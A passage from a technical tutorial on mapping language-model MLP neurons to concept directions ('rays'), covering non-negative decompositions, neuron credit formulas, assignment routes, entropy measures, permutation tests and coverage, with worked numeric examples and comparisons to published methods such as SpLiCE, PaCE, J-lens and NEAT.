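as small as possible. In the example, *medicine* gets a coefficient of 0 and *law* gets 3.6. The fitted vector is (2.16, 2.88), with energy 12.96, and the remainder is (−0.16, 0.12), with energy 0.04. These add up to 13 because the remainder of the best fit is always perpendicular to the fitted vector.

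*Medicine* gets nothing, even though the output extends 2 along its ray, because the overlap with *law* already accounts for slightly more than that. A vector of length 3.6 along *law* extends 3.6 × 0.6 = 2.16 along *medicine*.

If neuron 1 had an activation of 4, the output would be (3, 3) and the fit would use both rays, with 0.75 for *medicine* and 3.75 for *law*. The share of the fitted energy that belongs to ray k is

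c_k (m·r_k)

which comes to 2.25 for *medicine* and 15.75 for *law*. These add up to 18, the energy of the output, whereas the projected energies would be 9 and 17.64. A share can be negative only if some rays point partly away from each other, which can happen when a short list of concepts serves as its own contrast.

The pseudo-inverse readout of Gu and colleagues solves the same problem without the sign constraint. For the original output (2, 3), it gives −0.25 for *medicine* and 3.75 for *law*, with no remainder. However, a negative amount of *medicine* at the word "sued" is hard to interpret.

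Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, argue that negative coefficients seldom have a meaning, because concepts such as "tiger" have no opposite in the way that "day" has "night". They decomposed image vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Allowing negative coefficients improved the fit slightly, but the chosen concepts matched human captions less well, because those with negative coefficients were often absent from the picture. Even the vectors for antonyms did not point in opposite directions. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) also keeps the coefficients non-negative, although it learns its directions from data instead of fixing them in advance.

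### When there are many rays

A short list of rays usually has a single best fit. When there are more rays than dimensions, many combinations can fit equally well, so researchers look for a sparse one, which uses only a few rays. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) gives the usual formulation, in which each activation is a sparse, non-negative combination of feature vectors plus a small error.

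Orthogonal matching pursuit is one way to find a sparse combination. It picks the direction that best matches the unexplained remainder, refits the coefficients of all the directions picked so far, and repeats until it reaches a preset number of directions. In the example, a non-negative version would pick *law* first, because its dot product with the activation is 3.6, compared with 2 for *medicine*. The remainder then has a dot product of −0.16 with *medicine*, so adding *medicine* would improve the fit only with a negative coefficient. This version doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it stops.

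Another way is to add a penalty for large coefficients, as Bhalla and colleagues do:

‖m − (c_1 r_1 + … + c_K r_K)‖² + 2λ (c_1 + … + c_K)

The penalty sets weak coefficients to zero but also shrinks the others. With λ = 0.5, the coefficient for *law* falls from 3.6 to 3.1 and its energy from 12.96 to 9.61, so the energies of the fit and the remainder no longer add up to 13. A researcher who needs the energies can use the penalty to choose the rays, then refit the chosen ones without it.

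Neither method helps much when two rays are nearly parallel. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that guarantees of a unique sparse answer require nearly uncorrelated directions, and that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may be inherently correlated. If a list contained both *law* and *litigation*, a small change in the output could shift most of the energy from one to the other. Bhalla and colleagues pruned their list until no two concepts had a cosine above 0.9. In a neuron-to-ray map, it would make sense to merge two nearly parallel rays and report one figure for both.

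### Decompositions over thousands of concepts

Published decompositions use much longer lists of directions than a neuron-to-ray map needs. They include Bhalla and colleagues' SpLiCE and Luo and colleagues' PaCE, which is the most similar because its directions come from short texts written for each concept. The most detailed study of a language model is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its directions, called J-lens vectors, correspond to the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Each vector is the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce its token, now or later in the text.

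| Method | Vectors it splits | Fixed directions | Coefficients | Directions in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCE | Activations of Llama 2 chat models | 40,000, one per common word | Positive or negative | Depends on the penalty |
| SpLiCE | CLIP image vectors | 15,000 words and two-word phrases | Non-negative | 5 to 20 |
| J-lens | Residual stream of Claude models | One per vocabulary token | Non-negative | Usually at most 25 |

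For PaCE, GPT-4 wrote about 30 texts on each of the 40,000 words. The method decomposes each activation, sets the coefficients of undesirable concepts to zero and rebuilds the vector. It keeps the remainder, which may hold useful information missing from the list, such as grammar. In the 7B model, replacing a small set of emotion directions with 10,000 concepts raised the safety score of the responses from 50.2% to 57.6%. In a comparison of solvers, matching pursuit scored 63.1% with 50 directions and 70.8% with 200. An elastic net, which penalises both the size and the square of the coefficients, scored 72.0% in about half the time of matching pursuit with 200 directions. Longer lists and larger combinations therefore help with editing, but these scores don't show whether each coefficient measures its own concept correctly.

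A close fit doesn't show that either. When Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt image vectors from their concepts, the results were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions, though they were far better for classifying the images. The researchers suspect that CLIP also stores details unrelated to meaning, which a list of concepts cannot reproduce. A large set of directions will account for some energy whatever the directions mean, so its fit should be compared with that of a random set of the same size.

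The J-lens study keeps adding vectors until the next one improves the fit by less than a random direction would, which happens at around 25 vectors in the model's middle layers. Those vectors explain at most 10% more of the variance than the random set does. Several vectors may represent one broader idea, so their number is not a count of concepts. When the input was only the word "shark", for instance, the strongest readings also included "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

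Some related work lets the number of directions vary. *J-CoT* (2026) splits activations over the same kind of token-labelled directions with a non-negative elastic net, so the activation determines how many are used. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds a sparse combination of J-lens vectors that rebuilds a direction, and also ranks all tokens by their dot products with that direction. According to the Anthropic study, the two results differ because the vectors overlap. A ranking by dot product tends to list several near-duplicates, while a decomposition usually includes only one of them. The same applies to rays, so both the projected energies and the coefficients are worth recording.

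#### Energy is not importance

The Anthropic study also split concept vectors, computed with the one-word method, into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to swap it for another by changing the model's activations. Swapping along the J-lens part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size along the remainder.

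A small part of the energy affected the model's answer far more than the rest did. The rest may well matter for other things, and a different list of directions would divide the vector differently. But a researcher shouldn't assume that a ray with 2% of a token's energy is unimportant, or that one with 40% has a large effect on the answer.

A list of active concepts also doesn't show how they fit together. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-lens part of an activation records who did what to whom. In three open models from Google and Alibaba, a linear probe on the whole residual stream identified almost without error whether a person in a sentence was acting or acted upon. A probe on the J-lens part did worse than one on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. By analogy, "The patient sued the hospital" and "The hospital sued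 the patient" might have nearly the same energies on *medicine* and *law*.

### Crediting the neurons

The energy on a ray still has to go to particular neurons. On a token where m·r_k is positive, the credit of neuron i for ray k is

(a_i w_i·r_k)(m·r_k)

The first factor is the distance that the neuron moves the output along the ray, and the second is the distance that the whole layer moves it. On tokens where m·r_k is zero or negative, the projected energy is zero and so is every credit. Since the first factors add up to m·r_k, the credits add up exactly to the projected energy:

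| Neuron | Distance along *medicine* | Credit | Distance along *law* | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.8 | 6.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.76 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 12.96 |

The credit of −2 means that neuron 3 pushed against *medicine* on a token where the layer as a whole pushed towards it. If its activation were negative, the neuron would push towards *medicine*.

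When some credits are negative, the positive ones can exceed the total. On *medicine*, neuron 1 has a credit of 6 units when the total is 4, or 150%. If negative credits were set to zero, the credits would no longer add up to the total and the cancellation would be hidden, so it is better to sum the positive and negative credits separately. Gu and colleagues treat whole layers in a similar way. Each layer has a signed contribution along a chosen direction, the contributions add up to the net movement, and a separate measure adds up only the backward steps.

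When non-negative least squares has already shared out the overlap between rays, the credits should follow the coefficients. Replacing the second factor with c_k gives

c_k (a_i w_i·r_k)

Summing these credits over the neurons gives the ray's share, and summing them over all neurons and rays gives the fitted energy. In the example, the credits for *law* stay the same, while those for *medicine* all become zero.

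A neuron's credit can differ from the projected energy that would be lost if the neuron were silenced. Silencing neuron 1 would leave the output extending only 1.8 along *law*, and the projected energy would fall from 12.96 to 3.24, a drop of 9.72 compared with the neuron's credit of 6.48. If two neurons move the output by x and y along a ray, the square of x + y contains the term 2xy. The credit formula splits this term equally between the two neurons, but silencing either one removes all of it.

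The closest published relative of this formula works on larger parts of the model. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, write each embedding e in BERT, an older Google model, as the sum of four terms: the input, the attention layers, the MLP layers and the biases. They measure the importance of a term x as

(e·x) / ‖e‖²

and these shares always add up to 1. The MLP term had a share of at least 0.4 at most layers, while attention never averaged above 0.3. If e is the layer output in the example and x is what each neuron writes, the three neurons get 6/13, 6/13 and 1/13. The neuron credit uses the same idea, but measures everything along a ray instead of along the whole output.

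Another approach measures a term's contribution by its length, as *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) does for attention. The three neurons would then contribute 3, 2 and 1.41, which add up to 6.41, although the output's length is 3.61. A term's length doesn't show whether it reinforces the other terms or offsets them. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) reports two numbers per term, the ratio of its length to the total's and the cosine between the term and the total. Multiplying them gives the share of Mickus and colleagues. For neuron 3, a ratio of 0.39 and a cosine of 0.20 give 0.08, or 1/13.

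### Choices that change the figures

**Raw or centred activations.** The raw output shows everything the layer writes. Subtracting the average output over a large sample of text shows what is unusual about the current token. This is easy to do for single neurons, because subtracting the average output is the same as subtracting each neuron's average activation ā_i:

m − m̄ = Σ (a_i − ā_i) w_i

If the three neurons had average activations of 2, 0 and 2, the centred output would be (1, 2). Neuron 3 would get no credit on any ray because its activation equals its average. On *law*, neuron 2 would overtake neuron 1, 3.52 to 1.32.

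Centring suits rays computed as a difference of means, because such a ray also represents a change from a baseline. It also removes the layer's constant term, which no neuron supplies. Such constants can be large, and Mickus and colleagues found that the biases from all of BERT's layers made up as much as 23% of its final embedding. For CLIP, Bhalla and colleagues centred images and concepts on separate averages, because the two kinds of vector occupy different regions of the space. All three of their quality measures got worse without this step. The drawback of centring is that the result depends on the sample. If the sample consisted of hospital records, its average would contain so much *medicine* that an ordinary medical sentence might show none.

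Most models normalise a token's vector before passing it to a layer. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The result can still be split into parts that add up. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) normalises each part separately but divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, so the parts sum to the normalised vector.

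Raw outputs are the natural choice for a map of what neurons write, and normalised outputs for a map of what the next layer receives. Normalising changes how much each token counts. If the standard deviation is ten times larger on one token than on another, normalising reduces the first token's energies a hundredfold relative to the second's. The learned multipliers also change angles, so the researcher must compute the rays from vectors normalised in the same way. A few models, such as Gemma 3, also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so what a neuron adds depends on the size of the whole output as well as on its own activation. As Mickus and colleagues warn about their own split, terms that add up are not necessarily independent.

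In many language models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest, particularly on the first token of a text. Such a coordinate can dominate the projected energy even when the ray has only a small component along it. For example, suppose the other coordinates contribute 3 to an output's projection onto the *law* ray. If the large coordinate has the value 100 and the ray's component along it is 0.05, it adds 5 to the projection. The total becomes 8, and the projected energy rises from 9 to 64.

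Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a similar problem with directions that separate text from images. In two models that interpret and generate images, the direction for interpreting images overlapped with the dominant components of the activations, and removing it hurt performance broadly, not just on spatial tasks. In a third model, Chameleon-7B, removing the direction lowered accuracy on a spatial task by 15.2 percentage points more than on a logic task. Removing other directions with the same energy produced no such gap (−1.9 ± 3.6 points), so the amount of energy removed does not explain the gap.

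As a simple precaution, researchers can leave out the first token, then compute the map with and without the largest coordinates to see whether the credits change. They can also divide every coordinate by its standard deviation, if they recompute the rays on the same scale.

Squaring gives rare, strong activations a large weight. Suppose that, in 1,000 tokens, one neuron moves the output 10 along *law* on a single token, another moves it 1 on each of 50 other tokens, and no other neurons contribute along *law* on those tokens. Their credits add up to 100 and 50, although the second neuron moved the output five times as far in total. A neuron also gets more credit when other neurons move the output in the same direction. If it moves the output 0.2 on a token where the whole layer moves it 10 along the ray, its credit is 2, but if it makes the same contribution alone, its credit is 0.04.

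A map based only on energy may therefore miss neurons that write a concept weakly but often. Dividing each credit by the token's projected energy would make every token count equally, but the results become enormous when that energy is close to zero. It is safer to save the signed distance a_i w_i·r_k for every neuron, ray and token in the sample, or at least its running total, and to compare the neurons on both energy and signed distance.

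## Assigning neurons to rays

The credits show what each neuron did on a single token, but the finished map has one entry per neuron. The researcher can produce that entry by either of two routes. The response route measures what activates the neuron by running the anchor sets through the model and comparing the neuron's mean squared activation on each set. The weight route measures what the neuron writes by taking the cosine between its write vector and each ray, which needs no further text.

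### What each route measures

The response of neuron i to concept k is

M_ik = the mean of a_i(t)² over the tokens in anchor set k

and the weight route uses

cos(w_i, r_k) = (w_i·r_k) / ‖w_i‖

Mean squared activation is one of many scores that could be used for the response route. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 18 ways of matching neurons to concepts into a single framework. One of them is the mean activation difference, which is a neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

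The weight route is quick, but it doesn't show whether the neuron is ever active, and some alignment occurs by chance. In d dimensions, the cosine between a ray and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2. If write vectors were random, about 31 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer would have a cosine above 0.084 with any given ray. Real write vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so rays computed from shuffled anchors provide a safer baseline.

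Both routes contribute to the energy that a neuron writes. On token t, neuron i writes energy a_i(t)² (w_i·r_k)² along ray k. The activation is the same for every ray, so it cancels when the researcher averages over a sample and converts the results to shares. Suppose a write vector has cosines of 0.3 with *law*, 0.1 with *medicine* and 0 with *anger*. The squares are 0.09, 0.01 and 0, so 90% of the neuron's energy along the three rays lies along *law*, whatever the sample. The sample determines how much energy the neuron writes and, through the sign of the activation, whether it adds the concept or removes it. The activation doesn't cancel out of the credits from the previous step, because they also depend on what the rest of the layer writes.

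### When the routes disagree

A neuron can detect one concept and promote another, like the neuron that responds to hospital scenes but promotes legal terms. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines how common such differences are in 12 models with gated MLPs. A gated neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with each of two reading vectors, the gate and the linear input. It applies Swish or GELU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU, to the gate's dot product, then multiplies the output by the linear input's dot product to get its activation.

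Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between each of a neuron's two reading vectors and its write vector. They counted a neuron as writing a direction it detects if either cosine had an absolute value above 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons met this test overall, and 50% did in layers 7 to 11. For the other 75%, the weights give little reason to expect the two routes to agree.

The disagreement in meaning is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the remaining neurons had cosines that tended to fall on one side of zero but did not reach 0.5. Vectors at nearly right angles can also have related meanings. For example, one neuron in the 75% group of another model, OLMo-7B, appears to detect that a place word such as "here" or "therein" is likely to come next, and it promotes "there". Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples because they were easy to interpret, so this neuron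 may not be typical.

Neurons that detect a concept and then remove it are a bigger problem for the map. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the linear input and the write vector was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Suppose a late neuron detects *law*, but its write vector has a negative cosine with the *law* ray. The neuron will be strongly active on the *law* anchors, so the response route will assign it to *law* even though it writes against that concept.

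The ray in the map should therefore come from the weight route, with the response in a separate column. An entry such as "reads *medicine*, writes *law*" is more informative than either label alone.

### A worked example with four neurons

The researcher can turn scores from either route into shares. The invented example below uses mean squared activation on three anchor sets, A, B and C. Each share is the neuron's energy on one set divided by its total over all three:

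| Neuron | A | B | C | Total | Shares of A, B, C | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | shared: A, B |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | none: unselective |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.00, 0, 0 | none: too weak |

Neuron 1 clearly belongs to A. Neuron 2 is nearly tied between A and B. Neuron 3 is the strongest of the four, but its response doesn't distinguish between the concepts. Neuron 4 has a perfect share, so a ranking by share alone would put it first, even though it has almost no energy.

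The map therefore needs an energy floor, below which a neuron gets no ray. One option is 1% of the median neuron's total energy, which is 0.045 here and excludes only neuron 4. The floor should apply to the energy the neuron writes, a_i² ‖w_i‖², because a neuron with a small activation can still write a lot of energy if its write vector is long. If neuron 4's write vector had length 20, it would write 8 units of energy on A, twice as much as neuron 1 with a write vector of length 1. Its shares would stay the same, since the length multiplies all three energies equally.

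Neuron 3 might have an activation of 3 on every text the model reads. A constant activation like this can hide a real response. If the activation rose to 3.5 on A, the energies would be 12.25, 9 and 9, and the share of A would be only 0.40. Subtracting the usual activation of 3 first, as with the credits, gives energies of 0.25, 0 and 0, so the response is weak but entirely on A.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses a more careful version of this correction to find the neurons for elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for code. For example, the anchors for the keyword "for" are programs in which the word opens a loop, while most of the contrast programs contain it in a comment, a string or a name. For each neuron, Wilam subtracts the mean activation on the contrast programs from the mean on the anchors. The neuron's score is this difference divided by its usual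 spread at similar positions in ordinary code, and it is 0 for a neuron with a constant activation.

Dividing by the spread brings back the problem of neuron 4, because a neuron that hardly ever changes can get a high score from a tiny response. Wilam sets a minimum for the spread, and its exact value made almost no difference. The definition of "similar positions" mattered more, and with broader definitions the lists of top neurons kept a median of 73 to 87% of their members. Wilam also keeps the raw differences, which show the size of a response better than the standardised ones.

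### One ray, several or none

A hard assignment assigns each neuron to the ray with the largest share of its energy, while a soft assignment keeps all the shares. A hard assignment would count all 9 units of energy in neurons 1 and 2 towards A, so B would appear to have no neurons. A soft assignment gives 6.0 units to A, 2.3 to B and 0.7 to C. If new anchors swapped neuron 2's energies on A and B, its hard label would change from A to B, even though each of those shares would change by only five percentage points.

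Hard labels are easier to read and give a definite list of neurons to switch off. A reasonable compromise is to store the shares and assign a single label only when the largest share is above, say, 0.6. The shares don't show whether neuron 2 activates in different ranges for A and B.

Other methods also allow several labels or none. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) collects the sentences that activate a neuron most and assigns it every descriptor that appears often enough among them. Wilam lists the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for each Python element, which is 7,373 of the model's 147,456 neurons. With 169 lists, the average neuron is on about eight. Neurons for the "for" loop were especially common among those on many lists, so a map with one label per neuron would omit much of this overlap. But every element gets the same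 number of neurons, so the lists can't show whether the model uses more neurons for one element than another.

The map should record why a neuron has no ray. Neurons 3 and 4 both get "none", but neuron 3 has 75% of all the energy in the table, so leaving it out has a large effect on coverage.

### Measuring selectivity with entropy

Entropy summarises how widely a neuron spreads its energy over the concepts. If s_ik is the share of concept k, then

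H_i = −Σ s_ik log₂ s_ik

with zero shares contributing nothing. The result is 0 when all the energy is on one concept and log₂ K when K concepts have equal shares. Raising 2 to the power of H_i gives an effective number of concepts:

| Neuron | Entropy in bits | Effective number of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Neuron 4 again looks best, so entropy doesn't replace the energy floor. Entropy also measures selectivity only among the concepts on the list. A neuron that responds to *law* and to semicolons would appear perfectly selective if the list had no entry for punctuation.

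In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) use a measure that doesn't need a list of concepts. They trained models in which most layers keep only their 64 largest activations and set the rest to zero. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream rather than hidden units of the MLP, but the measure would work for either.

Their semantic entropy starts from a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. They keep the tokens whose average exceeds a threshold, which is 70% of the 99.9th percentile of these averages. For every pair of kept tokens, they take the cosine between the two embedding vectors and weight the pair by the product of the tokens' frequencies. They then sort the pairs by cosine into 1,000 bins. If p_b is the share of the total weight in bin b, the semantic entropy is

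H_sem = −Σ p_b log₂ p_b

which can be at most about 10 bits. In models with 24 layers, the average was 4.3 to 4.4 bits for the standard design and 3.0 to 3.7 bits for the sparse one. Takahashi and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that a neuron responds to tokens with related meanings.

This interpretation needs some caution because the formula measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If we ignore each token's similarity to itself, a neuron that responds to three unrelated tokens with pairwise cosines of 0.02 has an entropy of 0, because all three pairs fall in one bin. A neuron that responds to three related tokens with cosines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and equal weights has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The number of tokens also limits the entropy. Five tokens form only ten pairs, so their entropy can't exceed about 3.3 bits, however unrelated they are. Some of the gap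 between the two designs may therefore come from sparse neurons responding to fewer tokens. Reporting the average cosine and the number of tokens alongside the entropy would help to separate these effects.

Takahashi and colleagues also used low semantic entropy to choose neurons for steering. They labelled the neurons by hand from their strongest tokens and added a constant to one neuron's activation at every position. Increasing a "number" neuron turned the continuation of "Once upon a time" into a string of number words. Increasing a "work" neuron produced repetitive text about engines and a power plant, which fits the label less clearly. The sparse design also lowered accuracy on the easy set of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice questions, from 56.3% to 30.5% in the smaller of the two models with 24 layers.

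In a neuron-to-ray map, semantic entropy is most useful as a check on each neuron's assignment. A neuron that puts nearly all its energy on one ray but has high semantic entropy may also respond to a concept missing from the predefined list.

### Neurons with positive and negative activations

Squaring an activation removes its sign. A neuron with an activation of 2 throughout set A and −2 throughout set B has an energy of 4 on both, so it appears equally relevant to them, even though it adds its write vector on A and subtracts it on B.

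One remedy is to treat each neuron as two half-neurons. The positive half has activation max(0, a_i) and write vector w_i, and the negative half has activation max(0, −a_i) and write vector −w_i. Together they write what the original neuron writes, but each half can have its own ray. Avrahamy and colleagues similarly have a language model describe separately what causes a neuron's positive and negative activations.

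*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) shows why both signs matter. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. The study takes the neurons whose output along a toxicity direction fell during this training and groups them by whether their write vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four groups contributed to the reduction, so a map limited to positively active neurons that write towards toxicity would have missed three of the groups.

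In gated models, even the sign of the activation may not be enough. The activation is positive when the gate and the linear input both match the residual stream positively or both match it negatively, because two negatives multiply to a positive. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for examining gated neurons, therefore shows examples for all four sign combinations. One neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B has a write vector that closely matches "again". When both matches were negative, its activations never exceeded 1.58, and the strongest came mostly where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". The neuron's strongest activations overall, 3.48 and −5.12, came from other sign combinations that had no obvious connection with "again".

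The largest activation related to "again" is 1.58, which squares to about 2.5, while −5.12 squares to about 26. A response score based on energy would therefore mostly reflect text unrelated to the word the neuron writes. Using half-neurons would remove the −5.12 but still mix the 1.58 with the 3.48, so the researcher needs to record all four combinations for a neuron like this.

### How many assignments arise by chance

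A neuron can have a higher energy on one anchor set just because of the particular texts in it. A permutation test estimates how often this would happen if the concepts made no difference. The researcher computes a score for the neuron and concept, such as the mean energy on set A minus the mean on the other sets. The next step is to shuffle the labels among the texts, recompute the score, and repeat. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the p-value:

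p = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + the number of shuffles)

Adding 1 keeps the p-value from being exactly zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

The researcher should shuffle whole texts, because tokens from the same text are not independent. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, follows the same principle. It tests 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions each and treats the results as 12 observations, not 240.

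If every anchor has its own contrast text, swapping the two texts within some of the pairs takes the place of shuffling. The six pairs for *coldness* allow only 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, including the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016, so no neuron could pass a 1% threshold. Twelve pairs allow 4,096 arrangements.

Even with many texts, testing every neuron against every ray can produce many false assignments. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so ten rays require 143,360 tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that when no real effects exist, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the threshold. At a 1% threshold, that is about 1,430 assignments by chance. If the tests were also independent, almost one neuron in ten would get at least one unrelated ray.

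The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. Here the threshold would be 0.00000007, and a p-value that low would require about 14 million shuffles.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false assignments among those that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

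p_(i) ≤ (i/m) q

where i is its position in the order, m is the number of tests and q is the proportion to allow. All assignments up to that position pass. If 5,000 pass with q at 5%, up to about 250 of them may be false. The cutoff in that case is about 0.0017, so 600 shuffles would be just enough to reach it, though more would give better estimates. An error rate of 5% seems acceptable for a map that the researcher will test further.

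*Readable, Faithful, Used* uses another correction when searching for the best of 1,089 locations in a model. For every shuffle, it records the highest score at any location, then compares the real best score with these maxima. This method accounts for correlations between locations and doesn't need millions of shuffles. In a neuron-to-ray map, the scores would first need a common scale, since otherwise a few strong neurons like neuron 3 would produce nearly all the maxima. The study also chooses locations on one half of the data and scores them on the other, because the highest scores in a large search are usually partly due to luck.

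A test can also cover both strength and selectivity. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons specific to one concept in models of tabular data, computes a p-value for each. Under its assumptions about chance, the probability that one of C concepts has a share of at least s is

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

These are shares of a score that measures how unusual the neuron's response to each concept is. If energy shares behaved the same way, neuron 1's share of 0.80 would have a probability of 4% with three concepts, but only about one in two million with ten. The paper takes the smaller of the two p-values and corrects it for running two tests, so a neuron can qualify on strength or selectivity alone. A neuron-to-ray map requires both strength and selectivity, so the researcher should use the larger p-value.

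Wilam shuffled labels to test whole sets of scores rather than single neurons. For each of 31 Python elements, Wilam treated the scores of all the neurons in a middle layer as one vector and compared its length with the lengths produced by shuffled labels. The vector was a median of 10.7 times as long as the 95th percentile of the shuffled lengths. The scores as a whole are clearly not noise, but some of the 7,373 neurons on each list could still be there by chance.

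### NEAT, the nearest published pipeline

The published method most similar to the whole procedure comes from Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*. It starts with texts that express a concept and ends with a list of neurons:

1. They run the texts through the model and average the last layer's vectors, first over the tokens in each text and then over the texts. The result is the concept vector. They don't subtract a contrast mean.
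2. They feed the concept vector back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token, and record what each layer does with it.
3. For each neuron, they compute the layer's result with and without the neuron's output, and convert both directly to next-token probabilities, skipping any later layers. The neuron's score is the total change in log-probability over a list T of words related to the concept: E = Σ |log p_without(t) − log p_with(t)|, summed over the words t in T.
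4. They rank all the neurons by this score and keep the highest.

The main advantage of using a single concept vector is speed. Testing n neurons separately on m texts takes a number of passes proportional to n × m, and the concept vector reduces this to n.

NEAT differs from a neuron-to-ray map in ways that affect its results. It does not subtract a contrast mean, so its concept vector will consist largely of the component common to all text. The vector is also taken from the last layer but fed in at the first, where the model normally receives token embeddings. The score uses an absolute value, so neurons that suppress the target words rank as high as those that promote them.

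Kavuri and colleagues tested NEAT on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 774 million parameters. To find neurons for hate, they built the concept vector from 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments. They then switched off the top ten neurons and measured how well the model predicted the last token of ten sentences from the same set. For comparison, they chose neurons by seven simpler scores. The table groups scores with identical results, and lower figures mean more disruption. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the model ranks the correct token first, 1/2 if second, and so on:

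| How they chose the ten neurons | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.000065 | 0.0000053 | −12.2 |
| Effect on the top prediction for one sentence | 0.102 | 0.100 | −10.9 |
| Size of activation, alone or divided by the target's rank | 0.180 | 0.007 | −5.2 |
| Size of activation times length of write vector | 0.95 | 0.396 | −1.1 |
| Target's log-probability from the neuron alone, or the change in its probability | 1.0 | 0.853 | −0.19 |
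| Length of write vector | 1.0 | 0.987 | −0.01 |

NEAT causes the most disruption on every measure, but its lead over the method in the second row may come from a single sentence. That method's mean probability of 0.100 over ten sentences could result from failing on one and succeeding on the other nine. The mean log-probabilities, −12.2 and −10.9, are also consistent with this.

The results also don't show that the neurons are specific to hate. With NEAT's neurons switched off, the correct token typically ranked around 15,000th, and its probability was lower than a uniform guess over all 50,257 tokens would give it. Switching off ten neurons that GPT-2 needs for any text could produce the same result. Kavuri and colleagues do not report a test on harmless sentences or a comparison with random neurons.

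Their experiment on gender is more convincing. They built separate vectors from biographies in stereotypically male and female professions, and scored each neuron by its effect on words such as "he" and "king" minus its effect on words such as "she" and "queen", or the reverse. They then asked the model to infer the subject's gender from 400 other biographies. Switching off 11 "male" neurons reduced accuracy for men from 98.4% to 5.0%, while accuracy for women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Switching off a single "female" neuron reduced accuracy to 13.9% for women but only to 97.6% for men.

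General damage probably wouldn't produce such opposite effects. But the test compares the total probabilities of masculine and feminine words, and the method selected the neurons for their effect on such words, so the neurons may control gendered words rather than stereotypes. Kavuri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they switch off whole clusters of neurons with similar activations. In the setting with the smallest gap between men and women, accuracy dropped to about 42% for both.

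They also tested the neurons on 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes. The intact model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs, and switching off 11 "male" neurons reduced this to 50.3%. They count 50% as unbiased, but a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%.

Wilam includes the comparison with random neurons that NEAT lacks. For 16 Python elements, Wilam switched off the listed neurons and measured the model's loss where the grammar determines the next token. At the end of the model's main training, the loss rose by a median of 0.40 nats more than the average for random sets of the same size, equivalent to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 0.67. The increase exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 elements.

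## Measuring how much the map covers

Coverage is the fraction of a layer's neurons, or of its activation energy, that the map accounts for. No map covers everything, because some neurons get no ray and part of the layer's output lies along none of the rays. Measuring coverage requires several figures, since a map can do well on one and badly on another.

Neuron coverage is the fraction of the layer's neurons that have a ray or a share in several.

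Energy coverage has two versions. One adds up the energy that the assigned neurons write and divides it by the energy that all the neurons write. The other leaves the neurons aside and measures how much of the layer's output the rays can reproduce:

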